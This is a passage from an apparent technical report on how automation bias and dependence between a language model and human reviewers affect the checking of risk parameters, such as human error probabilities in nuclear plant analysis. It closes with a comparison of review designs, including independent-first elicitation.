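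Rosbach and colleagues also estimated that the program's prediction had a weight of 0.44 in the final number, and the participants' own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. In another study that they cite, general practitioners gave AI advice a similar weight, about 0.54, when they assessed patients' risk of cancer. People typically move only about 30 per cent of the way towards outside advice.

A weight of one half can be sensible, so it is more worrying that poor predictions also influenced the pathologists. Poor predictions had less influence than better ones, which suggests that the pathologists could partly recognise poor advice. Of all the results from outside risk analysis, this one probably applies most directly to *h*, because the participants were experts who had to give a number and could settle on a compromise.

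### The effort of checking

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a task much like checking a parameter against its source. Each of 2,784 online workers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure for one year and type of emission, attributed to an AI, and the worker had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared these figures by hand, which let them choose the errors.

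They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. Accepting everything would have given an accuracy of 43 per cent and rejecting everything 57 per cent. The workers achieved about 67 per cent, and how well they did depended greatly on the kind of error:

| Error in the suggested figure | Share caught | Comparable error in a risk parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits, as in a typing error | 82% | 0.0018 in the source becomes 0.0081 |
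| Figure from the wrong year or emission type | About 77% | A pump's probability of stopping while running, entered as its probability of failing to start |
| Figure that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% | A crew's response time taken from a different plant |

The workers could find most errors by comparing a number with a cell in the table. They missed most errors that required them to understand what the number meant, even though the rules were on every screen.

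The 31 per cent may reflect the difficulty of the emissions rules as well as too much trust in AI. One of the suggestions was correct, but recognising this required knowledge of two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 per cent of workers judged it correctly, and most rejected it. They apparently found the rules hard to apply whether a suggestion was right or wrong. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not determine how many of the mistakes the AI label caused.

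The experiment also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half of the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to supply a figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 against 66 per cent, though the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics.

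This trade is less attractive in a risk review, where accepting a wrong value usually does more harm than questioning a right one. Correcting a value also takes more work. Beck's workers could copy the correct figure from the table in front of them, but a reviewer who rejects *h* = 0.001 may need simulator records and a conversation with operators to arrive at 0.01. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, note that anyone who disagrees with a predicted quantity has to estimate a value or range themselves, which requires extensive knowledge of the subject. Letting reviewers mark a value as doubtful without replacing it would make objecting easier, though Beck's evidence suggests they would also question more correct values.

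Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or the workers may already have been doing their best.

Review time is also a poor indicator of how well someone checked. The workers took about 55 seconds per table whether the suggestion was correct or incorrect, and whether or not they judged it correctly. Slower workers did somewhat better once the analysis accounted for other differences between people, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. An organisation could not have found the missed errors from a log of review times.

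### Expertise and realistic tasks

Beck's workers were not emissions accountants, and Xu and colleagues warn that their own results might be very different with experts. Risk analysts could reasonably object that neither group resembles them.

Ziadeh and Knoche's survey supports this objection. Nine of the studies they collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of those that found it used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant training, such as medical students, but gave them work unlike their own. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the literature comes from participants who have no reason to review the AI's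 recommendations properly.

This qualification is important, but a count of thirteen studies supports little more than a suspicion. (The subgroups add up to ten studies with bias, not nine, so even the count is approximate.) A study with few experts can easily miss a moderate effect, so "no evidence of bias" may mean only that the sample was small. Expertise and realism also varied together, so the survey can't show whether the experts did better because they knew more or because they cared about the outcome. Only 12 of the survey's 41 papers tested the domain experts the system was meant for.

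The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study were experts doing a task from their own profession, and they still moved towards the program's bad predictions. More experienced pathologists relied on it less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the program) to 1 (adopting its prediction), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15). For a participant with average confidence, the study's statistical model predicts a reliance of about 0.65 with less than 5 years' experience and 0.47 with more than 15. Only two participants had less than 5 years' experience, so the figure for beginners is uncertain. But the result agrees with the systematic reviews that Stein cites, in which experts were less vulnerable than novices but still made both omission and commission errors.

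Years of experience may be too crude a measure of competence in risk analysis. Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into five parts: technical knowledge of the system, knowledge of standards, operational experience, understanding of the context, and judgement. Someone can know a safety standard by heart without understanding the system well enough to recognise a new failure mode. A specialist in human reliability might notice that a language model has misused a method but not know that a particular plant's crew needs 11 minutes to start the backup pump. An operator might know how long the crew needs but not whether 0.001 is a plausible probability. The experiments give no reason to expect that general seniority would protect either of them outside the part they know.

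The task itself can also lead experts to rely more on AI. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people do so when they have to predict something from incomplete data, and when a case is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Both conditions typically apply when reviewing a human error probability. This review is realistic work for a risk analyst, which should reduce automation bias, but it is also highly uncertain, which should increase it. No experiment has measured which effect is larger.

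### Time pressure

Theories of automation bias generally predict that people rely more on a machine when they are in a hurry. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by giving participants a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Wrong switches were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. In these cases, the final estimate was on average 27.8 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it. They did not test this difference for significance because there were so few cases.

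Their evidence for stronger anchoring is firmer. The weight of the program's prediction rose modestly, from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, and a separate measure of reliance also rose significantly. If a risk analyst moved from 0.01 towards a language model's 0.001 with these weights on a logarithmic scale, time pressure would lower the final value of *h* from about 0.0039 to 0.0033, so most of the damage would happen even without it.

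Rosbach and colleagues cite other studies in which time pressure sometimes increased reliance on automation and sometimes reduced it. They also point out that pathologists usually feel rushed by their caseload rather than by a timer. Risk analysts with a month to review 400 parameters are in a similar position, so an experiment that put a countdown on each parameter would not reproduce their working conditions well.

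### Attitudes to AI and confidence

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics rejected more suggestions, including some correct ones, but were more accurate overall. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

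It would be tempting to conclude that an organisation should choose sceptical reviewers, but scepticism had an unusual advantage in this experiment because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. Suppose that a sceptic catches 70 per cent of wrong values and rejects 15 per cent of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60 per cent and rejects 10 per cent. Their overall accuracy depends on how many values are wrong:

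| Share of values that are wrong | Sceptic's accuracy | Enthusiast's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 7 | 76% | 73% |
| 1 in 20 | 84% | 89% |

When errors are rare, the enthusiast is more accurate overall but still misses more errors than the sceptic. Whether an organisation should prefer the sceptic then depends on how much worse a missed error is than an unnecessary objection. For an important parameter such as *h*, the sceptic is probably still the better choice.

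In Rosbach and colleagues' study, participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates tended to rely slightly less on the program, although this result was of borderline statistical significance. Those who were more confident while using the program relied on it more. Average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.30 without the program to 3.64 with it. The links between confidence and reliance are associations, so agreement with the program may have produced the confidence rather than the other way round. Either way, a reviewer who feels sure of *h* = 0.001 after reading the language model's explanation may feel sure simply because of the explanation.

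### Slow, document-based review

A risk reviewer may have weeks, can ask the plant for simulator records, and usually has to write down the reasons for a decision. Several other people may review the decision afterwards. Stein considers these conditions a real advantage over those in a cockpit or an emergency room, and cites experiments on risky choices in which time pressure changed how people decided about losses. But Stein argues that slow review protects against error only as long as reviewers keep reasoning independently. Writing a justification forces them to deal with the evidence, unless they copy the language model's, which only makes the file look complete.

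The effects of a ten-second countdown are therefore the least likely to carry over. The difficulty that Beck's workers had with misapplied figures is a more plausible danger, because an extra week does not help a reviewer who never thinks to ask whether the crew times came from another plant. Large documents may make this worse. Stein notes that nuclear submissions are often too long for anyone to comprehend in full, which makes it tempting to accept an AI system's assurance that nothing is missing. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people who must search through a lot of text or images get tired and look only at what the AI has highlighted.

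Reviews that start out slow may also speed up. Siddique expects that managers who see an AI system draft an analysis in minutes will cut the time allowed for checking it, for example from 40 hours to 24. If the errors that reviewers miss aren't visible in the finished analysis, nothing discourages managers from cutting the time again.

The percentages from these experiments should not be used as estimates for risk reviewers. Four of Beck's seven scored suggestions were wrong, and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 62 per cent of Xu's test questions. Researchers make errors common so that they can collect enough in a short session. An organisation is unlikely to keep using a language model that gets most of its parameters wrong, so its reviewers will see far fewer errors and have less reason to expect them.

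Stein's main concern is how reviewers behave after months of mostly correct values, which the experiments can't show. Beck's workers spent about nine minutes on their ten tables. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong had no effect on how they treated the rest, which is mildly reassuring about first impressions but hardly evidence of how a reviewer would treat the five-hundredth parameter.

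Habituation could reinforce itself, because reviewers see only the errors they catch. Suppose a language model gets 5 per cent of values wrong and a reviewer catches half of these errors. The error rate then appears to be 2.5 per cent, which seems to justify less checking. If the reviewer then catches only one error in five, the apparent rate falls to 1 per cent, even though the language model has not improved. In many jobs, people eventually discover missed errors, which corrects this impression. A wrong human error probability for a rare accident may stay in the risk model for decades without any event to expose it.

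Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to find errors. Stein uses the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 to illustrate how skills can become fragile when automation normally does the work. After ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, the crew did not make the manual recovery the situation required, though Stein warns against blaming the accident on automation bias alone. The comparison with risk analysis is loose, since a reviewer has time to look things up and ask colleagues, but knowing what to look up is part of the skill. Analysts learn to question a value like *h* = 0.001 by working out such values themselves, watching crews in a simulator and finding out that an apparently simple action takes 11 minutes. If a language model supplies the first estimate for several years, newer analysts may get little of this practice, and the experienced ones who could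 have taught them will eventually retire.

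## When a human reviewer is an independent safeguard

Engineers usually combine several imperfect safeguards, so that an error has to get past all of them. A language model that proposes some wrong values and a reviewer who misses some errors could together let very few wrong values into a risk model, provided the reviewer does not tend to fail on the same values as the language model. Human reliability analysts have long had equations for this kind of dependence between failures, but they developed them for plant operators. Nobody seems to have measured the dependence between a language model and the person who reviews its parameters.

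### The argument for two imperfect checks

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an AI system can improve safety even if it makes many mistakes. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of AI systems on laboratory hazards. Its developers considered current models unsafe to deploy because they did not get above 70 per cent accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour objects that the test treats the AI system as if it worked alone. With the paper's example figures, the argument is:

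1. A person working alone misses 20 per cent of hazards.
2. An AI system working alone misses 30 per cent.
3. A hazard goes undetected only if both miss it.
4. The person's misses and the AI system's are independent.
5. Therefore 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent of hazards go undetected.

The two miss rates are hypothetical, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. If a tired person on a night shift misses 50 per cent of hazards, the same AI system reduces that to 15 per cent, an even larger gain.

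The assumption that a hazard goes undetected only if both the person and the AI system miss it requires the person to act on every real hazard the system reports. If people act on only 70 per cent of its correct warnings about hazards they had missed, the share that goes undetected is 0.2 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) = 10 per cent. Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on people's willingness to follow up the warnings. People who receive many false alarms may stop following up correct warnings, although the paper treats false alarms as a minor nuisance compared with missed hazards.

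Radpour supports independence by pointing out that a language model doesn't get tired, develop tunnel vision or grow used to unsafe shortcuts after months of routine work. This is a good reason to expect a person's lapses of attention to be unrelated to the AI system's mistakes, but the person and the system may still lack the same knowledge. In the two-pump plant, neither a language model nor an outside reviewer would know that the crew needs 11 minutes to start the backup unless someone gave them the plant's exercise records.

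The paper also cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent. This is evidence that AI support helps, but it doesn't show that the doctors' errors were independent of the AI system's. If they were independent and doctors took all the correct advice, the AI system must have been wrong in 55 per cent of cases, which would make it a very poor tool. Under the same assumptions, a system that was wrong in 20 per cent of cases would have reduced the errors to 4.4 per cent. If the system was that accurate, a result of 12 per cent would mean that doctors ignored some correct advice or often made the same mistakes as the system.

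Radpour discusses correlated errors and describes uncritical deference to wrong AI outputs as the most dangerous case, but then maintains, without measuring the correlation, that errors remain largely uncorrelated when the AI system works as an adviser or auditor. In that role, the AI system checks a person who is already doing the work. When an expert reviews a machine-generated value of *h*, the order is reversed, and the expert may have no opinion of their own before reading it. The multiplication is the same in either order, but independence is much harder to defend when one party has seen the other's answer first.

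### What dependence does to the result

The standard equations for dependence come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a human reliability method developed at Sandia National Laboratories. The draft of its handbook, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), discusses one person checking another's work. Often an analyst has no data on how well the checker checks, but knows that the checker would do the original task about as accurately as the first person. The analyst can then use the first person's error probability for the checker too, and adjust it for dependence. With no dependence, the probability that an error occurs and survives the check is the square of the original probability. Swain and Guttmann call this lack of dependence "most unusual". They also consider it unlikely that a checker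 would repeat every error, and expect most cases to fall between these two extremes.

THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five fit one formula:

P(second error, given the first) = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*,

where *k* is the probability of the second error on its own and *a* is the degree of dependence. With Radpour's miss rates, *k* is 0.2 for the person, and the AI system misses 30 per cent of hazards:

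| Level of dependence | *a* | Hazards the person misses, of those the AI system missed | Hazards both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20% | 6% |
| Low | 5% | 24% | 7.2% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 31% | 9.4% |
| High | 50% | 60% | 18% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 30% |

A person working without the AI system would miss 20 per cent. Low or moderate dependence therefore preserves most of the benefit, while high dependence removes nearly all of it. Above about 58 per cent dependence, the person would do better alone.

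A second check can make the result worse only if the person then misses hazards that they would have found alone. If the person worked as well as before, they would still find 80 per cent of the hazards, so they and the AI system could not jointly miss 30 per cent, only 20 per cent at most. Herberger and Boring, who compare THERP with ordinary probability theory, note a related inconsistency in how THERP's levels cover the possible range of dependence. With miss rates fixed at 20 and 30 per cent, the person could miss at most two-thirds of the hazards that the AI system missed, but complete dependence in THERP always means that the person misses all of them.

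Dependence can arise in two ways, one more damaging than the other. A reviewer and a language model may share a blind spot, for instance because both rely on the same published table. At worst, this makes the second check useless. The language model's output may also interfere with the reviewer's work, by discouraging a search or undermining a correct judgement, and the reviewer may then do worse than they would have alone. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI system's abilities, so interference occurs at least in office work.

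Dependence matters even more for a very careful reviewer. Suppose a reviewer would miss only 1 per cent of errors if their misses were independent of the language model's mistakes. Low dependence raises this to 6 per cent, moderate dependence to 15 per cent and high dependence to just over 50 per cent. Further training might halve the original 1 per cent, but it would hardly change the figure for high dependence, so the organisation would have to reduce the dependence instead.

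### How to judge the level

Swain and Guttmann explain the levels of dependence with a tax return. If someone adds up a column of figures and checks the total by adding the figures again in the same order, the dependence is high, because the person may well make the same slip in the same place. Checking from the bottom up instead makes the dependence low. If the person gives an accountant a believable but wrong record of expenses, the accountant depends on it completely, however good their arithmetic is.

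A reviewer of *h* can check the calculation perfectly and still accept 0.001 if the only description of the task comes from the language model and describes starting the pump as simple and quick. A reviewer who repeats the language model's steps with the original documents can catch a slip, but may follow the same wrong approach. A reviewer who starts from the crew's simulator times is using different evidence, so there is less reason to expect the same mistake.

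The handbook also advises analysts to assume more dependence between people with similar training, status and responsibilities, and between tasks close together in time or function. When in doubt between two levels of dependence, they should choose the higher one. If one person is checking another and the calculated chance that both fail is extremely low, analysts should reconsider the level they chose.

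A worksheet for SPAR-H, a simpler human reliability method, turns this advice into fixed rules. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, an NRC training course by Kelly and Boring (2009), reproduces it. The analyst notes whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time and in the same place, and whether the second action has additional cues. Dependence is complete if the same crew acts soon afterwards in the same place. It is moderate if a different crew acts soon afterwards, and low if a different crew acts later. No combination of these conditions gives zero dependence, which the analyst has to select separately.

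The worksheet also limits the credit for a series of checkers. The third error in a sequence must have at least moderate dependence and the fourth at least high. Suppose, by analogy, that a language model gets 30 per cent of values wrong and three people review them in turn, each of whom would miss 20 per cent of errors if there were no dependence:

| People who have reviewed the values | Wrong values left, if independent | Wrong values left, with low, moderate and then high dependence |
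|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 7.2% |
| Two | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Three | 0.24% | 1.4% |

Under these rules, the third reviewer removes only 40 per cent of the remaining errors, not 80 per cent. A file signed by all three reviewers is therefore about six times as likely to contain a given error as simple multiplication would give.

In practice, double checks may be less independent than the people who require them suppose. The consultancy Human Reliability (2024) summarises a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues of nurses giving medication. Nurses carried out more than 90 per cent of the mandatory double checks, but only 1 per cent of administrations had a truly independent one. Mandatory double checking had no significant association with medication errors. Hospitals may require it for the more difficult drugs, which could hide some of its benefit, but the 1 per cent figure is still worrying.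 In another study the consultancy describes, intensive-care nurses blamed the routine nature of the checks, competing priorities and the difficulty of finding a second checker. Risk analysts who review hundreds of parameters under a deadline probably face the same problems.

### How good the THERP values are

The equations make dependence look more exact than it is. According to Yang and Park, THERP's developers chose the values of 5, 14.3 and 50 per cent without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Swain and Guttmann themselves tell analysts to use data instead of the equations where data exist.

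Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from a simulator experiment in which students started up a reactor. They count the trials in which both of two actions failed (*m*) and those in which the first failed (*w*), and rearrange the formula:

*a* = (*m* − *wk*) / [*w*(1 − *k*)].

For eight pairs of actions, the estimates of *a* range from 20 to 100 per cent. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures, too few to establish strong dependence. If the first action failed in four trials, a single joint failure would make *a* about 25 per cent, so the method could not have detected a dependence of 5 per cent. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, which rules out an estimate of zero. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary. They took *k* from SPAR-H, where it is 0.001, because the experiment could not supply an error probability free of dependence.

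In the same analysis, dependence was about 40 percentage points lower when the two actions were different types of task. This fits the example of adding a column in the other direction, and suggests that a reviewer should do a different task rather than repeat the language model's work. However, dependence was 28 points higher when the two actions involved different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest that such actions may be phases of one task, such as making a diagnosis and then acting on it. Both results come from successive actions by the same student, so they may not apply to an expert reviewing a language model's work.

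In NRC's newer guidance on dependence for its IDHEAS-ECA method, the analyst asks how the first failure changes the conditions for the second, and represents the change by adding performance influencing factors or making existing ones worse. This seems better suited to reviews than choosing among five levels of dependence. A wrong value from a language model gives the reviewer a misleading number, a plausible reason to believe it and perhaps less time, all of which an analyst could list as changes in the reviewer's conditions. Nobody has yet worked out how much each of these should raise the probability of a missed error.

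### The competence shadow

Siddique tries to do this for hazard lists with a theory of the "competence shadow", the narrowing of an engineer's thinking by an AI system's analysis. It comes from the four obstacles to serial review mentioned earlier: the framing of the list, the effort of checking it, doubt about findings that the AI system did not share, and shorter schedules. For example, a list for a care robot might cover collisions and mechanical faults but omit hazards specific to users with dementia, which engineers would then find harder to think of. Checking a list also brings visible progress, while searching for missing hazards has no obvious end. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort on checking.

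If *A* is the share of hazards that the AI system finds, *H* the share that an engineer would find alone, and *s* the share of the engineer's ability that survives the four obstacles, then *n* reviewers and the AI system together find

*Q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)[1 − (1 − *sH*)ⁿ].

With Siddique's illustrative multipliers, *s* is about 0.10. When *A* is 0.65, *H* is 0.85 and there is one reviewer, the result is the 68 per cent reported earlier.

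For one reviewer, the formula is the THERP formula with *s* written as 1 − *a*, so Radpour and Siddique disagree only about the value of *s*. Radpour assumes that *s* is 1, which means zero dependence. Siddique's value of 0.10 means 90 per cent dependence, far above THERP's "high" level. With that value in Radpour's example, the person and the AI system would jointly miss 28 per cent of hazards instead of 6 per cent. Neither paper measures *s*, so neither can show that the other is wrong.

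### Checking Siddique's results

Siddique calculates how good an AI system must be before serial review stops doing harm. The paper prints a threshold of 0.74, but its formula gives

*A* ≥ *H*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *sH*) = 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914 = 0.84.

If an AI system found 74 per cent of hazards, human review would raise the total to only 76 per cent, nine points below the 85 per cent an engineer finds unaided. The correct threshold is almost as high as that 85 per cent. This strengthens Siddique's warning, because a reviewer who adds almost nothing can't compensate for an AI system that is worse than the reviewer.

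The comparison between serial review and independent analysis has a different problem. Siddique reports 68 per cent for serial review and 88 per cent when people and the AI system work separately and then combine their findings. But the first figure is for one engineer and the second for three. Using Siddique's formulas with equal numbers gives a fairer comparison:

| Arrangement | One engineer | Three engineers |
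|---|---|---|
| Serial review | 68% | 73% |
| Independent analysis | 84% | 88% |

Independent analysis still finds more, by about 15 points instead of 20. Oddly, though, the 84 per cent is slightly below what one engineer would find without any AI system. Siddique subtracts 12 points from the independent design for shared blind spots, but makes no such deduction from serial review or the unaided engineer. Without this deduction, one engineer and an independent AI system would find 95 per cent.

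Siddique's best result, 90 per cent, is for an engineer who completes an analysis before asking the AI system to find gaps in it. The paper says that a shortened schedule still affects the engineer's work, but the formula omits that effect. If the engineer loses as much time as in the serial example, the result falls to 67 per cent, slightly below serial review. Having engineers do their own analysis first is therefore not enough if managers also cut the time they have for it.

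Siddique makes a less important simplification by assuming that engineers who have 18 per cent of the time for independent search (30 per cent of a schedule cut to 60 per cent) find hazards at 18 per cent of their normal rate. They would probably do better, because people usually find the obvious hazards first. If they find a constant fraction of the remaining hazards in each additional hour, the total rises only from 68 to 71 per cent.

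The value of *A* matters much more. If an AI system finds over 85 per cent of hazards, the formula cannot give a result below the unaided engineer's, whatever the value of *s*. Siddique believes that current language models fall well short of the threshold for most tasks, and cites tests in which 64 per cent of responses contained useful information and only 19 to 37 per cent of generated scenarios were valid. These figures measure how much of the output is good, while *A* is the share of all real hazards that the output includes. A model could list every hazard along with much nonsense, or list three correct hazards and omit thirty. The 64 per cent figure also comes from a 2023 test, and several generations of language models have been released since then.

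### From missing hazards to wrong numbers

Both arguments concern missed hazards, and correcting a wrong parameter is different. When an engineer finds a hazard that the AI system missed, the team can add it to the list and keep the others. But if the engineer thinks *h* is 0.01 and the language model proposed 0.001, someone has to choose between the two values or justify one in between.

For parameters, the share of values that are wrong after the review is

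*ew* + (1 − *e*)*v*,

where *e* is the share of the language model's values that are wrong, *w* the share of those that the reviewer accepts, and *v* the share of right values that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. (This assumes that the reviewer corrects every error they catch.) The first term resembles Radpour's multiplication, but *w* must come from reviews of values that the language model got wrong. The reviewer's general error rate is not a substitute, because it averages in all the easy parameters.

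The second term has no counterpart in either paper. Suppose *w* is 50 per cent and *v* is 2 per cent. If the language model gets 10 per cent of values wrong, the review lowers the error rate to 6.8 per cent. If the model gets only 2 per cent wrong, the review raises the error rate to 3 per cent, because the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. That could still be acceptable if the reviewer catches the errors that affect the accident probability most, but an organisation can't assume that adding a person always reduces errors.

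Numbers do have one advantage over hazard lists. Two people who both overlook a hazard leave no trace, but two people who both get a probability wrong will often get different answers, and the difference warns them to look again. This works only if their errors are largely independent. Suppose that an expert and a language model each estimate *h* without bias, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, which is an error factor of about 7. The table shows what happens if their errors have a correlation of zero or 0.8:

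| Correlation of errors | Chance that the two estimates are within a factor of three | Standard deviation of their average, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 87% | 0.47 |

When their errors are correlated, the expert and the language model agree far more often, but their average is hardly more accurate than a single estimate, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. An organisation that judges its reviews by how often experts agree with the language model could easily mistake a lack of independence for good performance.

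Siddique's four obstacles are still a useful list of what could go wrong with *h*. A rationale that discusses only the pump control may keep the reviewer from thinking about diagnosis. The reviewer may spend an hour confirming a citation and no time asking operators how long the procedure takes. A reviewer who had 0.01 in mind may doubt that figure on seeing 0.001. A shorter schedule would make each of these more likely. But the 68 per cent and the threshold of 0.84 do not apply here, and there is no evidence that the effects multiply for parameters. A single plant record showing the 11 minutes could overcome the first three obstacles together.

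### Measuring the dependence

To measure how much protection a review provides, researchers need parameters with known values and two comparable groups of experts. One group estimates each parameter without seeing the language model's value, and the other reviews that value. Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment had only the second kind of group.

Suppose that there are 200 parameters, and that an answer counts as wrong if it is more than a factor of three from the known value. The results might look like this:

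| | Experts working alone | Experts reviewing the language model's values |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the 40 values that the language model got wrong | 12 | 22 |
| Wrong on the 160 values that the language model got right | 18 | 5 |
| Wrong in total | 30 (15%) | 27 (13.5%) |

If the experts' errors were independent of the language model's, those working alone should be wrong on about 6 (15 per cent) of the 40 values the language model got wrong. They are wrong on 12, so they and the language model tend to make some of the same mistakes. The experts who saw the language model's values are wrong on 22, and interference accounts for the additional 10. By Yang and Park's formula, the dependence is 18 per cent for the experts working alone and 47 per cent for those who reviewed the values. Reviewing the values lowers the experts' overall error rate slightly, from 15 to 13.5 per cent, but makes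 them a much weaker safeguard against the language model's mistakes.

The two causes need different remedies. An organisation could reduce shared blind spots by giving reviewers plant records that the language model did not have, or by choosing reviewers who know the plant better than the literature. To reduce interference, it would have to change when and how reviewers see the proposed value. An experiment that reported only the 22 errors could not show which remedy to try first.

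Even 200 parameters would give only a rough estimate of dependence, because most of the information would come from the 40 wrong values. With one expert per parameter in each group, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of interference would run from about 4 to 46 percentage points. Researchers could narrow the interval by having several experts judge each value, or by including more wrong values than the language model would normally produce. They would probably have to begin with pumps and valves, because few human error probabilities have known values. The dependence they found there might not apply to *h*, where experts have fewer records to consult and more reason to rely on the language model.

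## Review designs that protect the expert's own judgement

The simplest way to keep a proposed value from interfering with a reviewer's judgement is to show it only after the reviewer has written down their own estimate. That estimate may still be wrong, and the reviewer may later change it, but it did not come from the language model. Risk analysts are familiar with this procedure because they have collected private estimates from experts for decades. The experiments on whether it reduces over-acceptance come from medicine and from short tasks done mostly by online workers.

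The main designs differ in what the expert sees before forming an estimate:

| Design | What the expert sees first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Serial review | The language model's value and explanation | The expert accepts, changes or rejects the value |
| Independent-first review | The event's definition and the evidence | The expert records an estimate, sees the language model's value, and settles on a final one |
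| Separate estimates with a tiebreaker | The event's definition and the evidence | A second expert decides if the first expert and the language model disagree |
| Evidence only | Evidence that the language model has gathered, with no proposed value | The expert makes the only estimate |

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) calls the last arrangement "hypothesis-driven". This design removes the number that could anchor the expert, but the language model still selects the evidence the expert sees.

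### Independent-first review, step by step

Suppose that an organisation wants to use independent-first review for *h*. A coordinator, who makes no estimates, runs the process:

1. The coordinator fixes the definition of the event, including its deadline, so that the expert and the language model answer the same question.
2. The language model proposes a value, and the coordinator withholds it along with the explanation.
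3. The expert studies the plant records and writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate and the main reasons for it.
4. The coordinator locks this entry and then reveals the language model's value, range and explanation.
5. If the two estimates differ by more than an agreed factor, the expert looks for the reason.
6. The expert enters a final value and explains any change. Both original estimates stay on file.

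The third step protects the expert's judgement only if they work from the original documents. If they instead read a language model's summary of the plant records that describes the task as quick, they may accept that description even though they have not seen the model's estimate.

The procedure borrows from expert elicitation, where experts can anchor on one another. In a Delphi study, a method developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, experts answer separately, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates before and after a discussion, and a facilitator combines the second-round estimates mathematically. In SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), experts also start with private judgements, then discuss them and agree on one distribution, which should represent what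 a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

Murray and colleagues adopted IDEA for their cyber-risk models and asked for a most likely value with a confidence interval. A small extension of such a protocol could shield an expert from a language model's influence by treating the model's answer as another participant's and hiding it from the expert during the first round.

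Psychologists who study advice use nearly the same sequence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it as an initial prediction, advice and a final decision. An organisation that keeps both of the expert's estimates can therefore calculate the weight of advice for every parameter.

Recording the expert's confidence in the first estimate may also help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 answers from 27 people in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. For example, someone with a 50 per cent chance of switching at a confidence of 3 would have about a 37 per cent chance at 4 and a 25 per cent chance at 5. The analysis was exploratory. It adjusted for whether each answer was right, so confident people also tended to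 keep their wrong answers.

### The same compromise with a different record

An expert who estimates 0.01 and then sees the language model's 0.001 might reasonably settle on the geometric mean:

√(0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.003.

The anchored reviewer entered the same value under serial review. The file from that review shows a proposal of 0.001 and a correction to 0.003, which looks like a modest adjustment by a careful reviewer. Under independent-first review, the file shows that two estimates of the same probability differed by a factor of ten. Readers of that file therefore have a reason to question the 0.003 in the risk model, which they would not have after serial review.

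The organisation can widen the uncertainty range to reflect the disagreement. Under EMBRACE's rule, a median of 0.003 has an error factor of 7, which gives a 90 per cent range from about 0.00045 to 0.022 and a mean of 0.006. An analyst could instead keep both estimates, each with its own error factor, and give them equal weight. This would widen the range to between about 0.0002 and 0.03 and raise the mean to 0.008.

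When the expert and the language model disagree, finding out why is usually better than widening the range. If the expert finds that the model's estimate was based on 5 minutes for a task that takes this crew 11, there is no reason to average the two estimates, and *h* should stay at about 0.01. Widening the range is a fallback for disagreements nobody can explain.

The organisation has to decide in advance how large a disagreement triggers an inquiry. Suppose again that the expert and the language model each have a standard deviation of half a power of ten. If their errors are independent, a threshold of a factor of three sends half of all parameters to an inquiry, and a factor of ten sends about 16 per cent. With the higher threshold, though, an expert who estimated 0.009 instead of 0.01 would not have triggered an inquiry.

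### Tests of forced thinking and of order

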